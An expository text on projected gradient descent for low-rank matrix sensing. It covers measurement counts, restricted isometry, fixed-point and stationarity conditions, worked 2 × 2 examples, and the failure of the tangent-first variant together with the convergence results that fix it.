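# Projected gradient descent for over-parameterised models with low-dimensional structure: matrix sensing and nonconvex factorisation

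## Matrix sensing and the two meanings of over-parameterisation

Projected gradient descent minimises a function over a given set. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step, which usually leaves the set, and then moves to a nearest point of the set. The method is most useful when the set is small and the space around it is large. A model with far more parameters than data points may still have a recoverable answer, provided the answer belongs to a family whose members can each be described by a few numbers. Low-rank matrices are such a family, and matrix sensing is the problem of recovering one from linear measurements. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023) point out in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* that theorists also use the problem as a test-bed for deep learning, because it is nonconvex yet simple enough to analyse.

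### Rank, singular values and norms

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. If every viewer's film ratings are a mixture of the same two taste profiles, the table of ratings has rank at most 2, however many viewers and films it covers.

The singular value decomposition writes any $n_1\times n_2$ matrix of rank $r$ as a sum of $r$ matrices of rank one:

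$$X=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0.$$

The vectors $u_i$ are orthonormal, as are the $v_i$, and the numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values.

Three measures of a matrix's size come from its singular values. The Frobenius norm $\lVert X\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of them all. A matrix with singular values 4 and 3 has Frobenius norm 5, spectral norm 4 and nuclear norm 7. For a matrix of rank $r$, the nuclear norm is at most $r$ times the spectral norm, so at low rank switching norms changes a bound by only a modest factor.

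Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that truncating the singular value decomposition of $X$ to its first $s$ terms gives a best approximation to $X$ among matrices of rank at most $s$, in both the Frobenius and the spectral norm. They illustrate this with a 1224 × 1632 pixel photograph. Ten terms per colour channel reproduce its main features, and a hundred give a copy that is hard to tell from the original at first glance. The same truncation serves as the projection in projected gradient descent.

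The decomposition also shows how few numbers a low-rank matrix contains. The vectors $u_i$ have $n_1r$ coordinates, minus $r(r+1)/2$ for the conditions on their lengths and angles. The $v_i$ have $n_2r$ minus the same amount, and the singular values add $r$. The total is

$$r(n_1+n_2-r)$$

degrees of freedom. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 that is 197 + 197 + 2 = 396, against 10,000 entries.

### The sensing problem

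In matrix sensing there is an unknown matrix $X^*$ of rank $r^*$, the true rank, and the data are $m$ numbers

$$y_i=\langle A_i,X^*\rangle=\sum_{j,k}(A_i)_{jk}X^*_{jk},\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The measurement matrices $A_i$ are known. Write $\mathcal A(X)$ for the list of all $m$ inner products of a candidate $X$. The standard loss is least squares:

$$f(X)=\tfrac12\lVert\mathcal A(X)-y\rVert^2.$$

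In practice the $y_i$ also contain noise. Some authors divide the loss by $m$, which changes the step size but not the minimisers.

The best-known application is recommendation, where each $A_i$ has a single nonzero entry, equal to one, so each measurement is one known rating. Filling in the remaining ratings is called matrix completion. In quantum physics, a pure state of $N$ ions is a $2^N\times 2^N$ matrix of rank one, as Davenport and Romberg (2016) note in *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations*, so ten ions already give more than a million entries. In sensor networks, the matrix of squared distances between points in a plane has rank at most 4, no matter how many sensors there are.

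If $m$ is smaller than $n_1n_2$, the loss alone cannot identify $X^*$. The map $\mathcal A$ maps $n_1n_2$ dimensions to $m$, so its null space has at least $n_1n_2-m$ dimensions. Adding any matrix in the null space to $X^*$ leaves every measurement unchanged. With 1,000 measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix, the null space has at least 9,000 dimensions.

Low rank can remove this freedom. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, $x$), where $x$ is the only unmeasured entry. Any $x$ agrees with the data, but rank one requires the determinant $x-4$ to be zero, so $x=4$. Here the number of known entries, three, equals the number of degrees of freedom of a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one. But if the three known entries are all zero, every $x$ gives a matrix of rank at most one, so low rank no longer determines $x$. Having as many measurements as degrees of freedom is therefore not enough.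 Every nonzero low-rank matrix that might be the answer must also give at least one nonzero measurement.

### How many measurements identify a low-rank matrix

If two different matrices of rank at most $r$ produce the same measurements, their difference is a nonzero matrix of rank at most $2r$ that $\mathcal A$ sends to zero. Hence the measurements distinguish all matrices of rank at most $r$ exactly when the null space of $\mathcal A$ contains no nonzero matrix of rank at most $2r$.

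Candès and Plan (2010) prove in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* that fewer than $r(n_1+n_2-r)$ linear measurements cannot distinguish all matrices of rank at most $r$. For fixed matrices $U$ and $V$ with $r$ orthonormal columns each, the matrices of the form $UX^{\top}-YV^{\top}$ make up a linear space of dimension $r(n_1+n_2-r)$. If $m<r(n_1+n_2-r)$, $\mathcal A$ must send some nonzero member of this space to zero, and then $UX^{\top}$ and $YV^{\top}$ are two different matrices of rank at most $r$ with identical measurements.

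Random measurements come close to this lower bound. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011), in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*, study Gaussian measurements, in which every entry of every $A_i$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution. For one $n\times n$ matrix of rank $r$, fixed before the draw, $2nr-r^2+1$ measurements suffice with probability one. A single draw of $4nr-4r^2$ measurements suffices to identify all matrices of rank $r$. For 100 × 100 matrices of rank 2, the counts are 397 and 784. Both counts assume that the lowest-rank matrix agreeing with the data can be found, a problem that is NP-hard in general, so they are benchmarks for practical methods and don't guarantee that those methods will succeed with so few measurements.

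This reasoning parallels earlier work in compressed sensing, the recovery of a vector with few nonzero entries. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) matches concepts in one problem to their counterparts in the other. The correspondence is based on the fact that the rank of a diagonal matrix equals the number of nonzero entries on its diagonal. The table combines part of this correspondence with the counts that Eldar and colleagues give.

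| | Sparse vector of length $n$ | Low-rank $n\times n$ matrix |
|---|---|---|
| What is small | number $s$ of nonzero entries | rank $r$ |
| Measurements that identify one fixed object | $s+1$ | $2nr-r^2+1$ |
| Measurements that identify all such objects | $2s$ | $4nr-4r^2$ |
| Convex substitute for the count | sum of absolute values | nuclear norm |
| Gaussian measurements for the convex method, up to a constant | $s\log(n/s)$ | $nr$ |

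Magnetic resonance imaging is the standard example of sparse recovery. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer show a test image reconstructed from a random 30% of its Fourier measurements. The geometry differs from the low-rank case because sparse vectors lie in finitely many subspaces, one for each choice of nonzero positions, while the subspaces that make up the low-rank matrices vary continuously. Proofs for sparse vectors that treat the subspaces one at a time therefore need a new argument for matrices.

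### Over-parameterised in entries, or in rank

In one sense, a matrix-sensing problem is over-parameterised whenever the full matrix has more entries than there are measurements ($n_1n_2 > m$). This holds in every case of interest, because $n_1n_2$ independent measurements would reduce the problem to solving linear equations.

The other sense concerns the algorithm. Let $r$ now be the search rank, the largest rank the algorithm allows. Setting $r=r^*$ allows exactly the rank the solution needs, and $r>r^*$ allows more. In papers on low-rank methods, "over-parameterised" without qualification usually means $r>r^*$. Notation varies between papers; Xiong and colleagues, for instance, write $k$ for the search rank and $r$ for the true rank.

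A numerical example distinguishes the two meanings. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has true rank 2 and we take 3,000 Gaussian measurements of it. The problem is over-parameterised in entries whatever the algorithm does, because there are 10,000 entries and only 3,000 measurements. The method is over-parameterised in rank only if its search rank exceeds 2. At search rank 10, the allowed matrices have 1,900 degrees of freedom, still fewer than the number of measurements, and the true matrix is the only one of them that fits the data. This is because its difference from any other allowed matrix has rank at most 12. Matrices of rank at most 12 form a set of dimension 2,256, and a general theorem of Eldar and colleagues implies that, with probability one, the null space contains no nonzero matrix from a set of that size. At search rank 20, the allowed matrices have 3,600 degrees of freedom, and the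 bound of Candès and Plan implies that some pairs of them must share all their measurements. At search rank 100, every 100 × 100 matrix is allowed.

In *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing* (2026), over-parameterisation includes both raising the search rank and "lifting" the problem from the order of $nr$ parameters to the order of $n^2$ entries of a full matrix.

People usually choose $r>r^*$ because the true rank is unknown in most applications, and a search rank below it rules out the right answer. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, describe practitioners who set the search rank well above their guess of the true rank as a safety margin. According to McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, many choose a larger search rank even when they have a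 good estimate of the true one, because they believe the extra room makes the optimisation easier.

### Restricted isometry

Uniqueness is not enough for an algorithm. A gradient method works from the residual $\mathcal A(X)-y$, and a small residual is informative only if it implies a small error $X-X^*$. The restricted isometry constant $\delta_k$ expresses this requirement. It is the smallest $\delta$ for which

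$$(1-\delta)\lVert X\rVert_F^2\le\lVert\mathcal A(X)\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert X\rVert_F^2$$

holds for every matrix $X$ of rank at most $k$. Applied to differences, the inequality means that two low-rank matrices are about as far apart in their measurements as they are in their entries.

Recht and colleagues introduced the constant for matrices, but defined it with unsquared norms. Their $\delta=0.1$ allows the squared norm to change by a factor between 0.81 and 1.21, so it corresponds to $\delta=0.21$ in the squared version that later work mostly uses. In both versions, if $\delta_{2r}<1$, only one matrix of rank at most $r$ can fit noiseless data. Two such matrices would differ by a nonzero matrix $Z$ of rank at most $2r$ with $\mathcal A(Z)=0$, which would violate the left-hand inequality.

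When the search rank $r$ exceeds the true rank $r^*$, the error $X-X^*$ has rank at most $r+r^*$, so the relevant constant is $\delta_{r+r^*}$. Since $\delta_k$ never decreases as $k$ grows, increasing the search rank can make the condition harder to satisfy but never easier.

Gaussian measurements with variance $1/m$ per entry satisfy $\delta_k\le\delta$ with high probability once

$$m\ge C\,\frac{k(n_1+n_2)}{\delta^2}$$

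for some constant $C$. Halving $\delta$ thus costs about four times as many measurements. Recht and colleagues had an additional logarithmic factor, which Candès and Plan removed. Davenport and Romberg sketch the proof in three steps. For one fixed matrix of Frobenius norm one, $\lVert\mathcal A(X)\rVert^2$ averages to one, and the probability of a deviation larger than $t$ falls off like $e^{-cmt^2}$. Next, a finite net of matrices approximates all unit-norm matrices of rank at most $k$, so that good behaviour on the net carries over to the rest. Finally, the net has about $e^{k(n_1+n_2)\log(9/\varepsilon)}$ members at spacing $\varepsilon$, so the failure probabilities add up to something small as soon as $m\delta^2$ outgrows $k(n_1+n_2)$.

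This gives the growth rate of $m$ but leaves the constant open. With the constants Candès and Plan give, their argument requires more than 280,000 measurements for 100 × 100 matrices with $k=4$ and $\delta=1/2$, although each matrix has only 10,000 entries. In practice, far fewer measurements are enough. McRae and Zhang ran local optimisation on 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2 with 475 Gaussian measurements, a little over twice the 198 degrees of freedom, and observed no bad local minima at search rank 2.

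Restricted isometry has two further weaknesses. Recht and colleagues remark that checking it for a given set of measurements is at least as hard as the rank minimisation problem itself. It also fails in some of the most important applications, including matrix completion, where a rank-one matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved produces only zero measurements. *Guaranteed Rank Minimization via Singular Value Projection* (Meka, Jain and Dhillon, 2009) proves a version of the property for randomly chosen entries, but only over matrices whose singular vectors spread their weight evenly. Davenport and Romberg concede that Gaussian measurements model few practical situations. The case for studying them is that they permit clean theorems, which give work on less convenient measurements a starting point.

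### Two condition numbers

Restricted isometry is also a statement about curvature. Move from $X$ in a direction $E$ of Frobenius norm one, and the least-squares loss traces a parabola with second derivative $\lVert\mathcal A(E)\rVert^2$. Over all directions the smallest curvature is zero whenever $m<n_1n_2$, because of the null space. Over directions of rank at most $k$ it can be positive. Let $\mu$ and $L$ be the smallest and largest curvature along such directions. Their ratio $L/\mu$ is the restricted condition number, and

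$$\frac{L}{\mu}\le\frac{1+\delta_k}{1-\delta_k}.$$

If $\delta_k=1/3$, the ratio $L/\mu$ is at most 2, and if $\delta_k=1/2$, it is at most 3. McRae and Zhang convert the ratio back by rescaling the measurements so that $\delta=(L-\mu)/(L+\mu)$, which gives $1/2$ for a ratio of 3. The ratio is often more convenient because multiplying every $A_i$ by ten leaves it unchanged but makes $\delta_k$ too large to be useful. It also applies to losses other than least squares, with the second derivative in place of $\lVert\mathcal A(E)\rVert^2$.

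The target condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of $X^*$. Under the same measurements, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has $\kappa=1$, while one with singular values 10 and 0.1 has $\kappa=100$. Since $\kappa$ depends only on $X^*$, better measurements reduce $L/\mu$ without changing $\kappa$. The two condition numbers are easy to confuse in the literature, partly because McRae and Zhang write $\kappa_k$ for the restricted condition number.

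### Where descent can stop, and how fast it gets there

The least-squares loss is a convex function of the $n_1n_2$ matrix entries, so every point with zero gradient is a global minimiser. But the set of matrices of rank at most $r$ is nonconvex, because the average of two rank-$r$ matrices can have rank $2r$. Writing the matrix as a product of factors also makes the loss nonconvex as a function of those factors.

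A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. The smallest possible factored problem is to minimise $g(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Its global minimisers are the points with $uv=1$. The origin is also a critical point, with value $1/2$. At the origin, $g$ curves downwards along the line $u=v$ and upwards along $u=-v$. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, a critical point with at least one direction of negative curvature, and a small push along $u=v$ is enough for gradient descent to escape it.

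The function $g$ has no spurious local minima. A spurious local minimum is a point where a function is at least as low as at every nearby point, but higher than its lowest value elsewhere. Gradient descent that settles there returns a wrong matrix.

Theorems usually concern second-order critical points, which have zero gradient and no direction of negative curvature. These include every local minimum and possibly some flat points that are not local minima. McRae and Zhang explain that scalable local methods can in general guarantee convergence only to second-order critical points. If every such point is a global minimiser, this guarantee is enough to ensure convergence to a global minimiser. The corresponding results for noisy data are weaker. Shi and Ma describe theorems showing that every point outside a region around $X^*$ has either a large gradient or a direction of negative curvature,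 so gradient descent with small random perturbations finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time.

Convergence is linear when the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If the error halves each time, twenty steps reduce it about a millionfold, and each further decimal digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. Sublinear convergence is slower than any such rate. An error that falls like $1/t$ needs a million steps for the same reduction, and each further digit multiplies the total by ten. The search rank alone can determine whether convergence is linear or sublinear. For a symmetric factored problem started from small random values, Xiong and colleagues show that the squared error of gradient descent falls exponentially in the number of steps $T$ when $r=r^*$, but no faster than $1/T^2$ when $r>r^*$.

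## How a projected gradient step works

Projected gradient descent stores one matrix $X$ of rank at most $r$, the search rank, and updates it by

$$X^{+}=P_r\bigl(X-\eta\,\nabla f(X)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta>0$ is the step size, and $P_r$ replaces a matrix with a nearest matrix of rank at most $r$. In matrix sensing the gradient is

$$\nabla f(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\langle A_i,X\rangle-y_i\bigr)A_i,$$

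the sum of the measurement matrices, each multiplied by its own residual. If the measurements preserved the norm of every matrix exactly, this sum would equal $X-X^*$, and a step of size 1 would land on $X^*$. Measurements with a small restricted isometry constant come close to this only for low-rank matrices. The step therefore lands on $X^*$ plus an error, which is typically spread over many singular directions. Cutting the rank back to $r$ removes much of that error.

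### The projection and where the method came from

The projection $P_r$ truncates the singular value decomposition after $r$ terms. That this gives a nearest matrix is the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936. The distance from a matrix $Z$ to its truncation is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}(Z)^2+\sigma_{r+2}(Z)^2+\cdots}$$

in the Frobenius norm. The proof is short. Suppose the columns of the approximation must lie in some $r$-dimensional space $S$. The best choice is then to project every column of $Z$ onto $S$. This captures $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2$ of the squared norm of $Z$, where $w_i$ is the squared length of the projection of $u_i$ onto $S$. Each weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most $r$. The captured amount is therefore largest when the $r$ largest singular values have weight 1, which happens when $u_1,\dots,u_r$ span $S$.

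The method began with iterative hard thresholding for sparse vectors, which Blumensath and Davies studied in compressed sensing. It takes a gradient step and then keeps only the $s$ entries largest in magnitude. Meka and colleagues extended the idea to matrices in 2009 with singular value projection, which starts from the zero matrix. Goldfarb and Ma independently proposed a similar algorithm. Papers still call the matrix method projected gradient descent, iterative hard thresholding or singular value projection.

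The same update has a second reading, which Ha, Liu and Barber (2018), in *An equivalence between stationary points for rank constraints versus low-rank factorizations*, use to choose the step size. Completing the square shows that $X^+$ minimises

$$f(X)+\langle\nabla f(X),Y-X\rangle+\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert Y-X\rVert_F^2$$

over all $Y$ of rank at most $r$. This is a simplified model of $f$ near $X$, with the same curvature $1/\eta$ in every direction. If $1/\eta$ is at least the true curvature along the directions that matter, the model never lies below $f$, and lowering the model also lowers the loss.

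### A worked example

Let $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $f(X)=\tfrac12\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F^2$, with search rank 1. Start from $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$, which has the right rank but a column space orthogonal to that of $X^*$. The gradient there is $\mathrm{diag}(-1,0.4)$. Every matrix we project in this example is diagonal with nonnegative entries, so the projection keeps the larger entry and sets the other to zero.

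| Step | $\eta=0.5$: before projection | after | $\eta=0.2$: before projection | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.2, 0.32) | (0, 0.32) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0.2, 0.256) | (0, 0.256) |
| 3 | (0.875, 0) | (0.875, 0) | (0.2, 0.2048) | (0, 0.2048) |
| 4 | (0.9375, 0) | (0.9375, 0) | (0.2, 0.16384) | (0.2, 0) |

With $\eta=0.5$, the first gradient step makes the correct entry the larger one, so the projection switches direction immediately. From then on, the error halves at every step. With $\eta=0.2$, the gradient step raises the correct entry only to 0.2, and the projection resets it to zero. This repeats until the fourth step, when the wrong entry has shrunk below 0.2 and the projection therefore switches direction.

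In general, the comparison at step $k$ is between $\eta$ and $0.4(1-\eta)^k$. At $\eta=0.01$ the switch comes on step 368. Olikier and Waldspurger (2024), in *Projected Gradient Descent Accumulates at Bouligand Stationary Points*, solve the equivalent problem for two-entry vectors with at most one nonzero entry, and find that the method reaches the minimiser for every step size between 0 and 2. So a small step size only delays the switch here, but for other losses it can prevent the switch.

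### Tangent and normal parts of the gradient

Near a matrix of rank exactly $r$, the matrices of rank $r$ form a smooth curved surface. Write $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ orthonormal columns. Moving $X$ along the surface changes its column space, its row space or its singular values, and to first order all such changes have the form $UC^{\top}+BV^{\top}$. These matrices make up the tangent space at $X$. The normal space contains the matrices perpendicular to all of them, whose columns are perpendicular to those of $U$ and whose rows are perpendicular to the columns of $V$. Any matrix $Z$ splits into two such parts:

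$$Z_N=(I-UU^{\top})\,Z\,(I-VV^{\top}),\qquad Z_T=Z-Z_N.$$

The tangent space has as many dimensions as a rank-$r$ matrix has degrees of freedom, and the normal space has the remaining $(n_1-r)(n_2-r)$. For 100 × 100 matrices of rank 2, the normal space has 9,604 of the 10,000 dimensions.

In the worked example, the gradient $\mathrm{diag}(-1,0.4)$ at the starting point has tangent part $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$ and normal part $\mathrm{diag}(-1,0)$. The tangent part shrinks the wrong entry. The normal part contains all the information about the correct direction, but it affects the next iterate only if a single step makes it large enough to displace an existing singular value of $X$.

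### The fixed-point test

This competition between singular values also determines where the method can stop. A matrix $X$ is a fixed point if it is itself a nearest matrix of rank at most $r$ to $X-\eta\nabla f(X)$. Suppose first that $X$ has rank $r$. If truncation returns $X$, then it discards exactly $-\eta\nabla f(X)$. The discarded singular vectors are perpendicular to the retained ones, so the gradient has no tangent part. The largest discarded singular value, $\eta\lVert\nabla f(X)\rVert$ in the spectral norm, also cannot exceed the smallest retained one, $\sigma_r(X)$. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the singular value decompositions of $X$ and $-\eta\nabla f(X)$ together form one of their sum, and truncation can return $X$. The test, due to Ha and colleagues, is therefore

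$$\nabla f(X)_T=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\,\lVert\nabla f(X)_N\rVert\le\sigma_r(X).$$

*Critical-Point Characterization of Rank-Constrained Optimization and Global Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent* (Zhang, 2024) covers the remaining case, where $X$ has rank below $r$. Truncation to rank $r$ returns a matrix of rank below $r$ only when its input already has rank below $r$, and it then leaves the input unchanged. So such an $X$ is a fixed point only if the whole gradient is zero.

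A small change to the worked example brings out the role of the step size. Add a term that couples the two diagonal entries:

$$f(X)=\tfrac12\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F^2+0.4\,(X_{11}-1)\,X_{22}.$$

This is still a matrix-sensing loss, with four measurements and curvatures between 0.6 and 1.4, and $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ is still its only minimiser. At the old starting point $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$, the gradient is now $\mathrm{diag}(-0.84,0)$. Its tangent part is zero, and the second condition is $0.84\,\eta\le0.4$. With $\eta=0.2$, the gradient step gives $\mathrm{diag}(0.168,0.4)$ and the projection returns $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$, so the iterate never changes. With $\eta=0.5$, the gradient step gives $\mathrm{diag}(0.42,0.4)$, the projection keeps the first entry instead, and the iterates converge to $X^*$.

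The point $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$ is not a local minimum, because the matrix with rows $(2.5t^2,t)$ and $(t,0.4)$ has rank one and a lower loss for every small nonzero $t$. If the method starts from such a matrix with $\eta=0.2$, each step at first multiplies the off-diagonal entries by about 1.38, so it moves away from $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$. The test uses only first derivatives, so it cannot distinguish such a saddle from a minimum. Ha and colleagues also show that, at suitably small step sizes, every second-order critical point of the factored loss gives a matrix that passes the test.

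### What is lost without convexity

Most textbook proofs rely on projection onto a convex set having a unique nearest point and never moving two points further apart. Neither property holds for projection onto the set of low-rank matrices.

When singular values are tied, the nearest low-rank matrix may not be unique. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has infinitely many nearest rank-one matrices, since $uu^{\top}$ is at distance 1 for every unit vector $u$. An implementation returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, so theorems about the method have to hold for every choice.

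Near a tie the projection can magnify distances enormously. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.99)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.99,1)$ are about 0.014 apart, but their projections $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ are about 1.41 apart, a hundredfold increase. The situation is better when one of the two points already has low rank. If $X$ has rank at most $r$ and $Y$ is a nearest such matrix to $Z$, then $Y$ is no further from $Z$ than $X$ is, so the triangle inequality gives

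$$\lVert Y-X\rVert_F\le 2\,\lVert Z-X\rVert_F.$$

Taking $X=X^*$ shows that a projection can at most double the distance to $X^*$. The projection can still undo most of the progress from a gradient step. In the first example with $\eta=0.2$, the gradient step reduces the distance from 1.077 to 0.862, and the projection raises it to 1.050.

The loss is easier to control than the distance. Since $X^+$ is at least as close to $X-\eta\nabla f(X)$ as $X$ is, expanding the squares gives

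$$\langle\nabla f(X),X^+-X\rangle\le-\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F^2.$$

If the curvature of $f$ is at most $L$ along directions of rank up to $2r$, the largest rank that a difference of two iterates can have, it follows that

$$f(X)-f(X^+)\ge\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac1\eta-L\Bigr)\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F^2.$$

Zhang uses this bound to show that when $\eta<1/L$, every step that moves $X$ lowers the loss. For a convex set, the factor $\tfrac12$ in the first inequality would be 1, and the same argument would allow step sizes up to $2/L$.

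### Three grades of stationarity

If every step lowers the loss by an amount tied to the step's length, the steps must shrink, but this does not guarantee that the iterates approach a sensible point. Finding the global minimum over low-rank matrices is intractable in general, so theorems for arbitrary losses concern convergence to stationary points instead. Stationarity has several competing definitions at matrices of rank below $r$.

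The natural notion of stationarity is Bouligand stationarity, which requires that $f$ does not decrease, to first order, along any tangent direction at $X$, meaning any direction that stays in the set to first order. At a matrix of rank $s<r$, these directions form a cone rather than a linear space, and their part normal to the set of rank-$s$ matrices may be any normal matrix of rank at most $r-s$. The cone contains every rank-one matrix, so $X$ can be stationary only if the gradient there is zero.

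Proximal stationarity requires $X$ to be a fixed point of projected gradient descent for some positive step size. On some sets this is strictly stronger than Bouligand stationarity, but Olikier and Waldspurger prove that the two coincide for low-rank matrices.

Mordukhovich stationarity is weaker, requiring only that $-\nabla f(X)$ is a limit of normal directions at points approaching $X$. The zero matrix in the first worked example satisfies this. The negative gradient there is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, which is a normal direction at $\mathrm{diag}(0,t)$ for every $t\neq0$, and is therefore a limit of normal directions as $t\to0$. But at the zero matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ is a tangent direction, and it leads straight to $X^*$.

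| | At a matrix of rank $r$ | At a matrix of rank $s<r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mordukhovich | tangent part of $\nabla f(X)$ is zero | tangent part relative to rank-$s$ matrices is zero, and $\nabla f(X)$ has rank at most $\min(n_1,n_2)-r$ |
| Bouligand | same | $\nabla f(X)=0$ |
| Proximal | same | $\nabla f(X)=0$ |

The distinction therefore matters only at matrices whose rank is below the search rank. These are hard to avoid when the search rank exceeds the true rank, because $X^*$ is then one of them.

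### A cheaper step, and how it can fail

The singular value decomposition is the slowest part of projected gradient descent. Unless the gradient is sparse or has low rank itself, $X-\eta\nabla f(X)$ is a full $n_1\times n_2$ matrix with no useful structure. Each iteration has to find its leading $r$ singular values and vectors, and a line search has to do this for every step size it tries. Matrix completion is easier because the gradient is nonzero only at the observed entries.

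Schneider and Uschmajew proposed a variant that requires less computation and projects twice. It projects the negative gradient onto the tangent cone, takes a step in that direction, and then truncates. At a matrix $X$ of rank $r$, the first projection drops the normal part of the negative gradient, using only the matrices $U$ and $V$ from the previous truncation. The sum of $X$ and a tangent direction has rank at most $2r$, so the second projection needs only the decomposition of a $2r\times2r$ matrix, besides some matrix products and orthogonalisations. For a 600 × 400 matrix with search rank 15, that means a 30 × 30 decomposition. The variant also depends on $f$ only through its values on the low-rank set. *Finding stationary points on bounded-rank matrices* (Levin, Kileel and Boumal, 2022) describes this as arguably more natural.

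But the normal part can be essential. In the first worked example, the tangent-first method drops $\mathrm{diag}(-1,0)$ at every step and only shrinks the wrong entry. With $\eta=0.2$ the iterates are $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4\times0.8^k)$, which converge to the zero matrix. The length of the projected gradient, the usual measure of how close an iterate is to being stationary, is also $0.4\times0.8^k$ and tends to zero, but at the limit it is 1. Levin and colleagues call a sequence an apocalypse when this measure tends to zero even though its limit is not stationary. A program that stops when the measure is small would wrongly report success.

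A step size of exactly 1 avoids this failure, because the first step lands on the zero matrix and the second goes to $X^*$. Levin and colleagues construct a 3 × 3 example with search rank 2 in which no bounded choice of step sizes helps. Its loss is

$$f(X)=\tfrac12\lVert D(X_{1:2,1:2}-\mathrm{diag}(1,0))\rVert_F^2-\tfrac12(X_{33}+1)^2+\tfrac14X_{33}^4,\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac12),$$

where $X_{1:2,1:2}$ is the upper-left 2 × 2 block. Starting from $\mathrm{diag}(2,1,0)$ with step size 8/5, the tangent-first method converges to $\mathrm{diag}(1,0,0)$, and the projected gradient shrinks by a factor of 3/5 per step. All iterates have rank 2, so the bottom-right entry of the gradient belongs to the normal part and the method discards it every time. The minimum is near $\mathrm{diag}(1,0,1.32)$.

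They also prove that every matrix of rank below $r$ is the limit of an apocalypse for some loss, provided $r$ is smaller than both dimensions. Apocalypses occur because the tangent cone at the limit contains directions that the tangent spaces along the sequence do not approach. They cannot occur on convex sets or smooth surfaces.

### Why the full step avoids these limits

For projected gradient descent itself, the best result that Levin and colleagues knew of in 2022 guaranteed only Mordukhovich stationarity, which would not rule out convergence to the zero matrix in the example. Olikier and Waldspurger later ruled this out by proving that every accumulation point of the method (the limit of a subsequence of its iterates) is Bouligand stationary.

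This version uses backtracking, so each iteration starts with a trial step size and reduces it by a constant factor until the loss falls by a set fraction of the decrease predicted from the gradient. In its simplest form, the proof assumes that a subsequence of the iterates $X_k$ converges to a point $\bar X$ that is not Bouligand stationary, and derives a contradiction in three steps.

1. A tangent direction at $\bar X$ lowers $f$, so the set contains a nearby point in roughly that direction. The projection must be at least as close to $X_k-\eta\nabla f(X_k)$ as this point is. This forces the update to make a definite angle with the level surfaces of $f$, and backtracking therefore stops at a step size $\eta_k$ above some fixed positive number.
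2. Each step lowers the loss by at least a constant times its squared length. Since the losses converge to $f(\bar X)$, the steps shrink to zero, and the next iterates $X_{k+1}$ also converge to $\bar X$.
3. Because $X_{k+1}$ is a nearest point, its distance from $X_k-\eta_k\nabla f(X_k)$ equals the distance from that matrix to the whole set. Distance to a closed set is a continuous function, so the equality survives in the limit. Hence $\bar X$ is a nearest point to $\bar X-\bar\eta\nabla f(\bar X)$ for some $\bar\eta>0$. That makes it a fixed point, and so Bouligand stationary after all.

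The third step would fail for the tangent-first method, because tangent cones, unlike distances, can change abruptly in the limit. The fixed-point test gives the same explanation in terms of singular values. As the iterates in the first example approach the zero matrix, $\sigma_r(X)$ tends to zero, but the normal part of the gradient still has spectral norm 1. Eventually $\eta$ times that norm exceeds $\sigma_r(X)$, and the projection switches.

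The theorem holds for any closed set and any continuously differentiable loss. If the gradient is also locally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded near every point, the accumulation points are proximally stationary too. For least squares with a constant, sufficiently small step size, Olikier and Waldspurger credit the conclusion to earlier work by Themelis, Stella and Patrinos. The newer theorem also covers line searches and losses whose curvature has no global bound. Neither version gives a rate of convergence or implies that the limit is $X^*$, as the coupled example with $\eta=0.2$ shows. Guaranteeing convergence to $X^*$ or establishing a rate requires further assumptions on $f$.

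### Combining the cheap step with the guarantee

Since apocalypses can occur only where the rank drops, a method can use the tangent-first step, which takes less computation, almost everywhere and take precautions when a singular value becomes small. *Low-rank optimization methods based on projected projected-gradient descent* (Olikier, Gallivan and Absil, 2026) develops two such methods, each with a threshold $\Delta$. The first, a hybrid, takes a full projected gradient step whenever $X$ has a nonzero singular value of at most $\Delta$, and a tangent-first step otherwise. The second takes tangent-first steps from $X$ and from copies of $X$ with some or all of these small singular values set to zero, then continues from the result with the lowest loss. For both methods, every accumulation point of the iterates is Bouligand stationary.

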